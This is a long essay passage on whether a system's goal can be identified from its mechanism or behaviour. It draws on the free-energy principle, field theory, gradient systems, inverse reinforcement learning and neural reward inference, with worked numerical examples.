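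Critics object that a description that fits every persistent system can't reveal the goal of any particular one. For example, the room controlled by the thermostat with swapped leads ends up with low surprise, just as a correctly wired room does, but an observer has to know the temperature at which each room settles before calculating its surprise. The calculation then gives back that same temperature as the target, and doesn't reveal the dial's setting or what the manufacturer intended.

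A well-known puzzle about the free-energy principle is why animals don't all sit in a dark, quiet room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston's answer is that a creature whose model expects food and light would find such a room very surprising. This is a good answer, but it means that the differences between creatures' goals lie in their models. The observer also has to choose a period over which to measure surprise. Over a century, the matter in a mouse spends far longer as soil than as a mouse, so its least surprising state is not a living one.

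Friston has compared his principle to the principle of least action, which physicists use to derive equations of motion and don't test by itself. On this defence, the testable claims are in specific models, such as a proposal about how some part of the brain reduces its prediction errors. This is a reasonable way to defend a modelling method, but it means that support for a claim about a system's goal comes from the evidence for a specific model, not from the principle.

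### McShea's fields

The biologist Daniel McShea thinks people should look for a system's goal outside the system, not inside it. He introduced this view, now called field theory, in *Upper-directed systems* (McShea, 2012). *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) defines a field broadly, as a large physical structure that surrounds something and can influence it wherever it goes. Babcock and McShea think fields explain the persistence and plasticity that Nagel described. For example, a sea turtle can set out from many places, drift off course, and still find the beach where it hatched, because the Earth's magnetic field guides it wherever it is.

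Babcock and McShea's main example is the dung beetle, which rolls a ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. Researchers found that beetles that could see the Milky Way travelled in straight lines, while beetles wearing shields that blocked their view of the sky became disoriented. A description of only the beetle's nerves and muscles would leave out the Milky Way, which guides it. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) grants that the beetle also needs the right internal mechanisms, including a part of the brain that detects polarised light. But Babcock and McShea hold that only the field directs the beetle, and that "mechanism alone is blind".

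A field can differ from the ones physicists study. Caribou migrate partly to avoid mosquitoes, which together take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one animal. Each mosquito is much smaller than a caribou, but the whole population weighs about 96 million pounds at its summer peak in the Alaskan Arctic. Babcock and McShea argue that this population acts as a field, because the herd moves from where mosquitoes are dense to where they are sparse.

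The dung beetle is good evidence that a mechanism's surroundings can be essential to explaining its behaviour, but not that the field contains the goal. Two turtles from different beaches can swim in the same magnetic field and head for different places, so the difference between their goals must be inside the turtles. The same applies to the self-driving car in *Field goals* (2022), which satellite signals guide to a waypoint. Every car in the area receives those signals, but one goes to the station and another to the airport because they have different destinations stored. The Milky Way gives the beetle a fixed direction, but getting away from the pile matters only because of other beetles.

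Babcock and McShea also allow a field to be inside an organism, as long as it is outside the part it directs. They describe experiments by the biologist Michael Levin in which researchers cut the head and tail off a flatworm and altered the electrical state of what was left. The worm grew a head at each end, and did so again each time they removed both ends, although its genes had not changed. Someone who looked only at its genes would predict the wrong shape. But the voltages in its tissue are also low-level states, so the example shows that investigators may overlook the relevant states, not that low-level states are insufficient.

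The theory is also unfinished. *Purpose Agency and Field Theory*, the John Templeton Foundation's description of a grant for research on it, acknowledges that more work is needed on what counts as a directing field and how a field directs what is inside it.

### Goals an agent sets for itself

People also pursue goals that neither help them survive nor come from their surroundings, such as finishing a maze for fun. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could generate such goals. A subjective function depends on features of the agent itself, whereas an ordinary objective function scores every agent by the same external standard. The agent uses its subjective function to choose its next goal.

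In Gershman's model, the agent picks a goal and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The value *V* of a goal is the discounted reward the agent would in fact get on average, and *V̂* is the agent's estimate of it. At each step, the prediction error is the reward received, plus γ times the new estimate, minus the old estimate. If the agent adds up its discounted prediction errors while keeping its way of estimating fixed, the estimates at intermediate steps cancel, leaving:

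expected prediction error = *V* − *V̂*

The agent chooses the goal with the highest expected prediction error. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a familiar goal is two steps away. Its value is 0.81 and the agent estimates it correctly, so the expected prediction error is 0. A second goal is four steps away and has a value of 0.66, but the agent hasn't learnt the route well and estimates only 0.20. The expected prediction error is 0.46, so the agent chooses the second goal. An agent that maximised value would choose the familiar goal every time. Once Gershman's agent has learnt the route to the second goal, it stops choosing that goal too and moves on to another.

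To use this rule, the agent needs information beyond *V̂*, such as a record showing that its first estimates for new mazes are usually too low. If *V̂* is its best estimate, it otherwise has no reason to expect the true value to be higher.

Gershman connects the idea to some puzzling behaviour. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons chose an option that gave food half the time over one that always did, as long as coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that they underestimated the value of the uncertain option and so were pleasantly surprised. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid being tested, which fits the theory if they expect an unpleasant surprise. The theory explains both cases rather easily because it lets Gershman assume pessimism in the pigeons and optimism in the people. It gets some support from the fact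 that the pigeons' preference appears mainly when there is a long delay between light and food, since a longer delay should make their estimates less accurate.

If an agent works this way, an observer who knows its surroundings and abilities must also know its estimates to predict its next goal. Those estimates are inside the agent, so examining the mechanism would help. But the origin of the rule for choosing goals also needs explaining. Gershman asks why agents don't simply find every state infinitely rewarding, and answers by appealing to selection, since an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't survive long.

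Whether such a goal counts as the agent's own is also partly a matter of convention. Gershman notes that one can always rewrite the model as a single ordinary task by moving the agent's internal states into its environment. Hunger, for instance, becomes a state of the environment if the agent's boundary is drawn around its decision-making system instead of at its skin.

### Hurricanes and balls in bowls

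The main objection to attributing goals to self-organising systems is that the same reasoning would attribute goals to things that hardly anyone thinks have them, such as a ball in a bowl or a hurricane. The ball returns to the bottom after a push. The hurricane does more to keep itself going, since its winds evaporate water from a warm sea, the vapour condenses and heats the rising air, and the rising air draws in more wind.

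Ashby could accept that both perform selection, because by "selection" he meant only that a system leaves some states and stays in others. His position is consistent, but selection in that sense gives us no reason to ascribe a goal to the system.

Babcock and McShea accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, but only minimally, because it is so simple. They add that their concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree is sensible, but the scale can't measure only persistence and plasticity, because a ball returns to the bottom of a smooth bowl more reliably than a turtle finds its beach. The scale would also have to measure complexity, and it isn't obvious why complexity should make something more goal-directed.

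Defenders of the free-energy principle can also distinguish a ball, which responds only to the forces acting on it now, from animals, some of which seem to predict the results of actions they haven't yet taken. This distinction is plausible, but it depends on how the animal works inside, not on the fact that it persists. Gershman's proposal would exclude both the ball and the hurricane, since neither estimates the value of anything. But it would presumably exclude plants as well, and Gershman offers it as a theory of how agents choose goals, not of which things have them.

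The organisational account gives the clearest reason for excluding the ball. Mossio and Bich point out that a slope constrains how a ball rolls, but the rolling doesn't help produce the slope. They exclude the water cycle for a similar reason. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea and the sea produces clouds, but the shape of the land that directs the rivers doesn't depend on the cycle for its existence. An investigator can test for this dependence by stopping the process and seeing whether the structure that guides it remains.

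Hurricanes are harder to exclude. The 2009 definition of function doesn't apply to their parts, but Mossio and colleagues list hurricanes among self-maintaining systems, and on their account such systems have goals. Mossio and Bich report that researchers disagree about whether these systems help to maintain the conditions they need or whether external factors alone maintain those conditions. If hurricanes do help, Mossio and Bich accept that they have a goal in a minimal sense, although they have almost nothing else in common with organisms.

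*Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* (Rider 2024) discusses two stranger cases that Garson has used to press the objection. A gas leak in a laboratory may last because it knocks out any scientist who comes to fix it. A panic disorder may last because each attack makes the sufferer more anxious and so more likely to have another. Garson argues that organisational accounts would give both functions. The three conditions seem to exclude the leak, because knocking out scientists doesn't produce the gas or the hole in the pipe. They exclude the panic disorder only if the system is the whole person, whom the attacks don't help to maintain. If an investigator treats the disorder itself as the system, it may meet all three conditions, because its fear and its bodily symptoms each help to sustain it.

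Rider replies that Garson treats the account as a strict definition, but that it is better judged as a general model, by how well it guides research. Biologists have used it to study how breast tissue forms, for example, by working out which constraints on the cells matter and varying them in the laboratory. That is a good reason to keep using the model. But if usefulness decides whether the person or the disorder is the system, the choice depends partly on what the investigator wants to explain, much as functions do in Cummins's account.

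## Whether a complete mechanism fixes one objective

Someone who knew every state of a system, and every rule by which those states change, could predict everything it would do. Whether those rules fit only one objective is a separate question, called the problem of identifiability. If several objectives fit, better measurements of the system can't narrow them down, because the investigator already knows its complete mechanism.

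### Rescaled objectives

The mildest ambiguity concerns scale. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, consider theories in which a brain adjusts the strengths of its synapses to lower some loss *L*. Suppose an investigator has worked out the learning rule and confirmed that each small adjustment lowers *L*. The rule then also lowers σ(*L*) for any function σ whose slope is always positive, because by the chain rule a small adjustment changes σ(*L*) by the slope of σ times the change in *L*. For example, if *L* is never negative, the same rule lowers *L*, 3*L* and *L* + *L*², and all three are lowest at the same synaptic strengths.

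This does little harm, because all these losses put the possible settings in the same order. An investigator who had the wrong loss would still know which of two settings was better, and what the system would give up to get it. The choice of σ starts to matter when outcomes depend on chance. For example, given a choice between a certain loss of 6 and a coin toss between losses of 0 and 10, a system that minimises its average *L* should take the toss, which has an average loss of 5. A system that minimises the average of *L* + *L*² should take the certain loss, because that average is 42 for the certain loss and 55 for the toss.

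Bredenberg and Savin also mention a more serious ambiguity, in which one objective "masquerades" as another. Some neuroscientists have proposed that certain synapses adjust to keep a cell's excitatory and inhibitory inputs in balance. Others think the balance is a side effect of learning to predict sensory input. These are different objectives, and a brain could in principle achieve one without the other, but the same adjustments may improve both.

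### Any steady descent is steepest descent

One might try to choose between such objectives by looking at the path a system takes. Many theories of the brain assume steepest descent, in which a system always moves in the direction that lowers its loss fastest. If a system follows the steepest descent of one function but lowers another less directly, the first seems the better candidate.

But which direction is steepest depends on how one measures distance, because the steepest direction is the one that gives the greatest drop for a step of a fixed length. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) describes a mountaineer who plans a route at right angles to the contour lines on a map, unaware that the map is skewed. The route still leads to the summit, but it is not the steepest one on the real mountain. The mountaineer could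 correct the route with an accurate map, but when the axes are the strength of a synapse and the probability that it releases its chemical signal, nobody knows how large a change in one counts as the same distance as a given change in the other.

A strict Lyapunov function is a function that falls whenever the system is moving. In *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) proved that if a system has such a function, some way of measuring distance makes the system's motion steepest descent on it. The measure can vary from place to place, and the theorem guarantees it everywhere except where the system is at rest.

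The proof builds the measure of distance point by point. At each point, it defines the direction of motion as perpendicular to the function's contour, then sets the unit of length along that direction to give the correct speed. This works as long as the motion crosses the contour, which it must if the function is falling. Distances along the contour can be almost anything, so many measures suit each function. Bárta extends the proof to a wider class of equations in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*.

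The exception for resting points excludes less than one might hope. Surace and colleagues give the example of *x*′ = −*x*, where the prime means rate of change, so *x* shrinks towards zero. The function *x*⁴ decreases throughout this motion, but the measure of distance that makes the motion steepest descent on *x*⁴ shrinks to nothing at zero. Bárta shows that if a system typically spirals into its resting point, as a pendulum does when friction slows it, then no smooth enough function has a suitable measure of distance at that point. In both cases the construction still works at every other point, which covers all of the system's motion.

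A cooling metal rod whose ends are held at zero degrees is a physical example. Bárta shows that its cooling is steepest descent on the total squared temperature and also, with a different measure of distance, on the total squared slope of the temperature along the rod. One state can have a lower value than another on the first quantity but a higher value on the second. Suppose the temperature along one rod forms a single smooth hump that peaks at 1 degree, and the temperature along another forms a hump and a dip of 0.6 degrees each. The second rod has the lower average squared temperature, 0.18 against 0.5, but its average squared slope is 44% higher. Cooling lowers both quantities in both rods, so neither watching a rod cool nor knowing the law it follows gives a reason to call one quantity rather than the other its objective.

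Surace and colleagues apply this point to brains. A 2007 theory used steepest descent with ordinary distance to predict how a neuron would adjust two features of its response. A 2013 theory used the same loss with a different measure of distance and predicted different adjustments. In general, a measure for *n* variables requires *n*(*n* + 1)/2 functions, so a theorist modelling ten synapses must choose 55. Because the measure can be chosen so freely, finding that a circuit follows steepest descent on some loss is weak evidence that the loss is its goal. Surace and colleagues suggest using biology to limit the choice, for instance by treating two changes as equally long if they require the same amount of energy from a cell.

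### Caring more or changing more easily

A pair of equations is enough to show what remains unknown. Suppose a controller keeps a museum room at a set temperature and humidity. Let *x* be the temperature error in degrees and *y* the humidity error in percentage points, and suppose that they shrink independently, with time in hours:

*x*′ = −*x* and *y*′ = −2*y*

After an hour, 37% of the temperature error *x* and 14% of the humidity error *y* are left. Two candidate objectives are *A* = *x*²/2 + *y*² and *B* = *x*² + *y*², where lower is better. *A* changes at the rate −*x*² − 4*y*² and *B* at the rate −2*x*² − 4*y*², so both fall until the errors are gone.

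| State of the room | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree too warm, humidity right: (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Temperature right, 0.8 points too humid: (0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The warm room scores higher on *A*, and the humid room scores higher on *B*. Rescaling never changes the order of the rooms, so it can't turn one objective into the other.

The motion is steepest descent on *A* if a degree and a percentage point count as equally long steps, and on *B* if a degree counts as about 1.41 times as long. So one can describe the controller as caring more about humidity, or as caring equally about both and finding temperature harder to change. Many other weightings would also work, since *ax*² + *by*² always falls during the motion if *a* and *b* are positive. The equations establish that the room ends at zero error in both, and every function that falls throughout the motion must be lowest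 there. But they don't determine how much error in one is worth accepting to reduce error in the other.

Forcing a compromise between the two errors would not show whether the controller's objective is *A* or *B*, because the result depends on how the compromise is forced. Suppose a fault makes it impossible for the errors to add up to less than 1. The best the controller could then do by *A* is an error of 2/3 in temperature and 1/3 in humidity, and by *B* it is 1/2 in each. If the fault pushes both errors up equally hard, they settle at 2/3 and 1/3, which would seem to confirm *A*. If it pushes the humidity error up twice as hard as the temperature error, they settle at 1/2 each, which would seem to confirm *B*.

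This conclusion holds for a controller that consists only of the two equations. If it also had a chip that calculated *B* for each possible setting and chose the lowest, an engineer could read *B* from the chip, as with the heater program that scores every amount of heat. The two equations would then no longer be the complete mechanism, because the description would also have to include the chip's states. The ambiguity is worst for systems that reach a target without representing it.

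### Which voltage counts as 1

Even when a mechanism calculates something, its physical details may not determine what it calculates. For example, an electronic gate might output 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. An engineer who counts 5 volts as 1 and 0 volts as 0 will call it an AND gate, since its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. An engineer who counts 0 volts as 1 and 5 volts as 0 will call the same gate an OR gate, since its output is then 1 when at least one input is 1.

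| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 5 V counts as 1 (AND) | If 0 V counts as 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 and 0 | 0 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Whether relabelling changes a goal depends on what the goal is about. Suppose the gate controls a metal press. Each input is at 5 volts while the operator holds down its button, with one hand for each button, and the press moves only if the output is at 5 volts. One engineer will say that the press moves if both hands are on the buttons, and the other that it stays still if either hand is off. Both are describing the same rule, which protects the operator's fingers equally well either way. Relabelling doesn't change a goal that consists of physical states, such as an uninjured hand. But if the goal is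 to compute AND, it includes the labelling convention, which is supplied by the people who read the output.

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a general definition that makes this dependence explicit. A decoding map assigns a state of an abstract machine to each relevant physical state. The physical system implements the machine if, starting from any physical state that maps to machine state *y*, it later reaches a physical state that maps to the state the machine would reach from *y*. The engineer who builds a computer chooses the map in advance, but nobody chose one for a brain, a cell or an ant colony, so a scientist has to infer or impose it.

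Many systems fit infinitely many machines under this definition. Wolpert and Korbel's argument uses a universal computer, which runs a given program on given data. If the scientist considers only starting states that contain one particular program, the system implements only that program. Choosing different starting states gives a different program. They therefore ask which set of machines a system implements, without assuming that one of them is the right answer.

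The map itself may also perform the computation. For example, a scientist could do a sum and then "decode" the initial state of a stone as the answer. To prevent this, Wolpert and Korbel suggest limiting how much computation the encoding and decoding may require, for example by requiring their running time to grow no faster than some power of the length of the data. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't help with the gate, because swapping 0 and 1 takes almost no computation.

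### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that the problem is much worse than in the gate example. In 1988 Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a limited number of states by a fixed rule. Suppose an automaton without inputs alternates between states A and B. A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄. If we define A as "*s*₁ or *s*₃" and B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, as the automaton would. Searle argued similarly that the molecules in the wall behind him must be moving in some pattern with the same structure as a word-processing program. He concluded that computation is something observers assign to things, not a physical property of them.

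If any physical system could count as running any computation under some labelling of its states, looking for a goal in a mechanism would be hopeless. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that runs an internal search using an explicit score, and even a rock would then meet that definition.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a program only if it would also have gone through the right steps from a different starting state or with a different input. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do. If the outdoor temperature had been 5 degrees instead of 10, the heater program would have chosen 15 degrees of heat, but nothing in the rock would have changed to match. Chalmers found that this requirement is not quite enough, because a rock with a reliable internal clock and a state that works like a dial can imitate any automaton that takes no inputs.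 He therefore also required the automaton's state to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object, and these parts to depend on one another in the right way.

This is a convincing answer to Putnam and Searle, and it explains why a list of the states a system has passed through is much less informative than its rules of change. The gate differs from the rock because it meets Chalmers's requirement under both labellings. All four input combinations give the right output whether one reads the gate as AND or as OR. So his reply rules out the absurd interpretations but leaves a few sensible ones, and the wiring around the gate may determine which one applies.

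### Wanting to win and failing to lose

A system's goal is also ambiguous if the system may be bad at achieving it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function, a score for each state or action, from its behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent acts optimally or with only random errors. People make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what one can infer without that assumption.

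They split an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and it includes all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the policy perfectly has to find a pair (*p*, *R*) that produces it. Any reward function fits the policy, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores its input and produces the observed policy.

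Suppose a woman plays excellent chess. One explanation is that she wants to win and picks the moves that best serve that aim. Another is that she wants to lose and always picks the moves that serve that aim worst. If the planner *p* and reward *R* fit her play, so do −*p* and −*R*, where −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as a penalty. Both explanations predict the same move in every possible position, so watching more games can't show which is right.

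The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The two explanations of the chess player are almost equally simple by this measure, because they differ by only two minus signs.

Three other explanations are about as simple as any can be:

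1. She has no preferences, and her planner produces these moves whatever the reward.
2. In each position she gets a reward for the move she in fact makes, and she takes the largest immediate reward.
3. In each position she gets a penalty for the move she in fact makes, and she takes the largest immediate penalty.

Any pair that fits the policy contains enough information to work it out, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. These three are close to that minimum because each adds only a few symbols to the policy. The second amounts to the goal of doing what the system already does, an empty goal that McGregor and colleagues found for every deterministic system.

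Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than these, because it would have to specify each of a person's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and change their minds when someone argues with them, which suggests that a reasonable explanation contains choices that the policy doesn't determine. Armstrong and Mindermann give evidence for this claim but don't prove it. Their proofs of other results assume a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short. In a language designed to make the right explanation one symbol long, Occam's razor would favour that explanation, but someone would have to know it already to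 design the language.

Since the observer can't rule out any reward function, someone trying to help the agent could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible result. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

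The result is less damaging to claims about targets. Both explanations of the chess player predict the same checkmates, so the only doubt is whether she wants the outcome she reliably brings about.

### Whether opening the system helps

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only an agent's policy, the full map from the agent's inputs to its outputs. In the post *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong calls this black-box knowledge and contrasts it with white-box access to the agent's internals.

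Looking at the mechanism should rule out several explanations. For example, one explanation is that the chess player would make the same moves whatever the reward. That describes a table of moves fairly well, but it is false of a program that uses a score to search for moves.

The minus signs are harder to eliminate. The heater program scores adding *h* degrees of heat when it is *d* degrees outside as −(*d* + *h* − 20)², and picks the highest score. Suppose a programmer copies the program but drops the minus sign and makes the copy pick the lowest score. The two programs always choose the same heat, the amount that brings the temperature closest to 20 degrees, and hardly anyone would say that they have opposite goals. Whether a number in the code is a reward or a penalty therefore depends on what the selecting step does with it.

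Someone could still insist that both programs have the goal of keeping the room as far from 20 degrees as possible, and that their selecting step always fails. Improving the selecting step doesn't refute this. If a programmer lets it choose *h* in tenths of a degree instead of whole degrees, the room gets closer to 20, which the same person will describe as a further loss of competence. Rejecting this description requires assuming that a part which reliably selects by a score serves the system's goal rather than defeating it. This is a modest assumption, and how such systems arise supports it, because neither designers nor natural selection would be likely to keep machinery that always worked against its purpose.

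The difficulty with people is that their wants and mistakes may not come from separate parts of the brain. A man who buys lottery tickets may overestimate his chances, or he may know them and enjoy a week of hoping. A neuroscientist who found one signal in his brain for his estimate of the chances and another for the pleasure of hoping could check which was high. But the neuroscientist would first need a reason to think the first signal was an estimate of his chances, and Biehl and Virgo's interpretations show that internal states can fit more than one set of beliefs.

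### Varying the environment

Assuming that an agent always acts optimally removes much of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide what remains into two kinds. Representational ambiguity arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what is optimal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Experimental ambiguity arises because an agent's behaviour in one environment may be optimal for reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

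They proved that an experimenter who can change how actions lead to states, while keeping the states the same, can remove all the experimental ambiguity in a small number of experiments. For example, a mouse that chooses food over water, and water over an empty box, reveals the order of the three but not how much more it values one than another. If the empty box is assigned a value of 0 and the food a value of 1, the experimenter can measure the value of water by giving the mouse two levers, one that always leads to the water and one that leads to the food with probability *q* and otherwise to the empty box. If the mouse chooses the gamble when *q* is 0.5, then water is worth at most 0.5 to it. The experimenter can try 0.25 next and keep halving the range, which gives the value of water to within a thousandth after ten experiments.

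Experimenters can often offer only some environments. Amin and Singh show that, in this case, always choosing the most informative environment next does nearly as well as the best possible plan. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, to predict what will be good in tasks the learner hasn't seen. It points out that if a human and the learner work together in only one environment, the ambiguity remains even when the human actively helps.

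Someone who knows the complete mechanism could do these experiments on paper by calculating what the system would do in each environment. But the method works only if the system would act optimally in each one. The mouse might, if it had time to learn how the levers worked. The museum controller would keep following its two equations in any building, which is why the forced compromise revealed more about the fault than about the controller. Changing the environment can't separate the two explanations of the chess player either, because the reversed planner would still choose the same moves as the ordinary one.

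Even if an agent acts sensibly on an internal model of the world, its behaviour in familiar environments may not be enough to predict what it will do in new ones. In 2025 Bellot, Richens and Everitt derived bounds on how much one can predict in such cases from behaviour alone.

Amin and Singh also found that no experiment can rule out a reward function that gives every state the same reward, because anything an agent does is optimal under it. Their definition of success therefore allows the learner to report any reward if the agent's true reward is constant.

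### Recovering a reward from neurons

Strong enough assumptions make it possible to infer a reward function from a network's activity. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (Chalk, Tkačik and Marre, 2021) treats each neuron as an agent that decides whether to fire. Some states of the network earn a reward. The neurons maximise the average reward minus λ times a coding cost, which is the information that each neuron's firing carries about the other neurons and any external input. If λ is large, neurons that maximise this objective can respond only weakly to one another.

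For a network that receives no outside input, Chalk and colleagues derive a formula for the reward of a state. Write σ for the state of the whole network and σᵢ for whether neuron *i* is firing. With one correction, the formula is:

*r*(σ) = λ Σᵢ ln [ *p*(σᵢ | the other neurons) / *p*(σᵢ) ] + a constant

The denominator is how often neuron *i* is in its present condition overall, and the numerator is how often it is in that condition given the other neurons' present conditions. A state gets a high reward if the neurons' conditions make one another more likely. The formula is corrected here because the published version also multiplies the sum by the number of neurons, which doesn't follow from the equations before it. The extra factor doesn't change the order of the states, but it exaggerates the reward relative to the coding cost.

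Suppose two neurons each fire half the time and are in the same state 80% of the time. With λ set to 1, the reward is 2 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.94 when they match and 2 ln(0.2/0.5) = −1.83 when they don't. The formula gives one reward function, up to a constant and a scale, because the coding cost already fixes what is difficult for the neurons. The coding cost has the same role here as the measure of distance had for the museum controller.

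In their main demonstration, Chalk and colleagues simulated a network of eight neurons with an input that could take two values. The reward was 1 if exactly two neurons fired under one input or exactly six under the other, and 0 otherwise. They optimised the network for this reward and then tried to recover the reward from the network's activity. No formula gives the reward when the network has an outside input, so they searched numerically for the reward function that made the observed activity most probable. They did not assume that the reward depended on the number of neurons firing, so they had to estimate a separate value for each of the network's 256 states under each input. Of these 512 combinations of state and input, 56 were rewarded.

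The recovered values fell into two groups, and the higher group contained exactly the states with two neurons firing for the first input or six for the second. Chalk and colleagues had to rescale the values to compare them with the true 0 and 1, as expected from Amin and Singh's representational ambiguity. They note that the rule would have been hard to guess from how each neuron responded. Recovery also needed plenty of data, and the recovered values matched the true reward better as they used more samples.

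In a second simulation, Chalk and colleagues gave seven neurons an input of seven black-or-white pixels and optimised the neurons to carry as much information as possible about whether four or more pixels were on. Each neuron's firing changed smoothly as more pixels were on, with no sign of a threshold at four. But the inferred reward followed two curves, one for inputs with fewer than four pixels on and one for the rest, so it revealed the threshold.

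Inferring the objective is much harder for larger networks, because the number of states doubles with each neuron and a network of 100 has about 10³⁰. Chalk and colleagues used an approximation for a ring of 12 neurons that was rewarded whenever exactly four neighbours fired together. Under this approximation the activity no longer determines the reward, so they had to add an assumption about what sort of reward to expect. Three assumptions gave a reasonable fit to the true reward. But one of them, that only the total number of active neurons mattered, gave poor predictions of how the network would behave after they raised the coding cost and optimised it again.

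The method also assumes that all the neurons share one reward, that each is optimal given how the others behave, and that coding is their only cost. Chalk and colleagues accept that the results could be misleading if the network is only roughly optimal. They also point out that any omitted cost, such as the energy a neuron uses to fire, will appear in the inferred reward, so states with a lot of firing would seem less desirable. Including such costs in the reward is a reasonable way to predict activity, but it brings back the museum controller's ambiguity between giving something less weight and having more difficulty doing it.

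### A network that nobody optimised

Chalk and colleagues had optimised all the networks in these tests themselves. But the formula needs only the probabilities of a network's states, and it will return a reward for any network in which every state sometimes occurs, whether or not the network was optimised.

The same formula can be applied to two small magnets that heat keeps flipping at random. Each tends to line up with the other, so they point the same way 80% of the time. The formula gives a reward of 0.94 for pointing the same way and −1.83 for pointing opposite ways, as it did for the neurons. The magnets' rule for flipping also matches the rule that optimal neurons with this reward would follow. So nothing in the states or the rules would distinguish magnets that physics aligns from neurons that someone trained to agree. The formula in effect treats any correlation between the parts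 as a preference, so if the magnets were too far apart to affect each other, every state would get the same reward.

An investigator could tell that the theory doesn't apply to some unoptimised networks by comparing the rules it predicts with the real ones. Suppose neuron 1 tends to copy neuron 2, while neuron 2 tends to do the opposite of neuron 1. The pair then cycles through its four states, spending a quarter of its time in each, so the formula gives all four the same reward. With equal rewards, the theory predicts that the neurons will ignore each other, because responding would add coding cost, but these two do respond to each other. This check catches networks that circulate, but misses any whose parts influence one another equally in both directions, as magnets do.

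A better test, proposed by Chalk and colleagues, is whether the inferred reward predicts how a network adapts when conditions change. They used the reward inferred from the eight-neuron network to predict how its neurons should respond after one cell was lost or one input became rarer, and the predictions improved with more data. In these simulations, though, they produced the adaptation themselves by optimising the altered network for the same reward, whereas living brain tissue would have to adapt on its own. If one magnet were removed from a large group, the others would keep flipping by the same rules, but a network that was still learning to fire two or six times would change its rules until it did so again.

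An investigator who knows the complete mechanism could look for this difference without removing anything, because the mechanism includes the rules by which connections change. But a network may stop learning after training. Its connections are then as fixed as the forces between the magnets, and its mechanism no longer includes the process that optimised it.

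## What recordings from chips and neurons reveal about function

Neuroscientists use standard methods to infer what a circuit does from recordings of some cells, partial maps of the connections and the effects of damage. It is hard to tell how good these methods are because nobody knows the right answer for a brain, but they can be tested on a machine that people already understand. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines neuroscientists studying computers this way. One measures the heat that each part of a computer gives off during different tasks. Another tests a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer, notices that those with a faulty display have damaged video cards, and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. These findings are true, but they don't provide enough information to build a computer.

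### Three games on a simulated chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did such an experiment on a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation built from that wiring gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

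Jonas and Kording tested whether neuroscience's methods would lead to a description of how the chip computes, not what it is for. The benchmark was the good description engineers already have, which covers Marr's two lower levels. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that adds consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

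To imitate brain damage, they forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A neuroscientist might conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading, because each transistor helps carry out a simple, general operation such as addition. Suppose damage to one transistor breaks a single instruction, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses it while starting up. Only Donkey Kong will fail the test, but any other program that needed the instruction would fail too, and testing a fourth game might have revealed this. The result also depends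 on the kind of damage and the measure of success. A transistor stuck on can have a different effect from a missing one, and some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may matter after the first frame.

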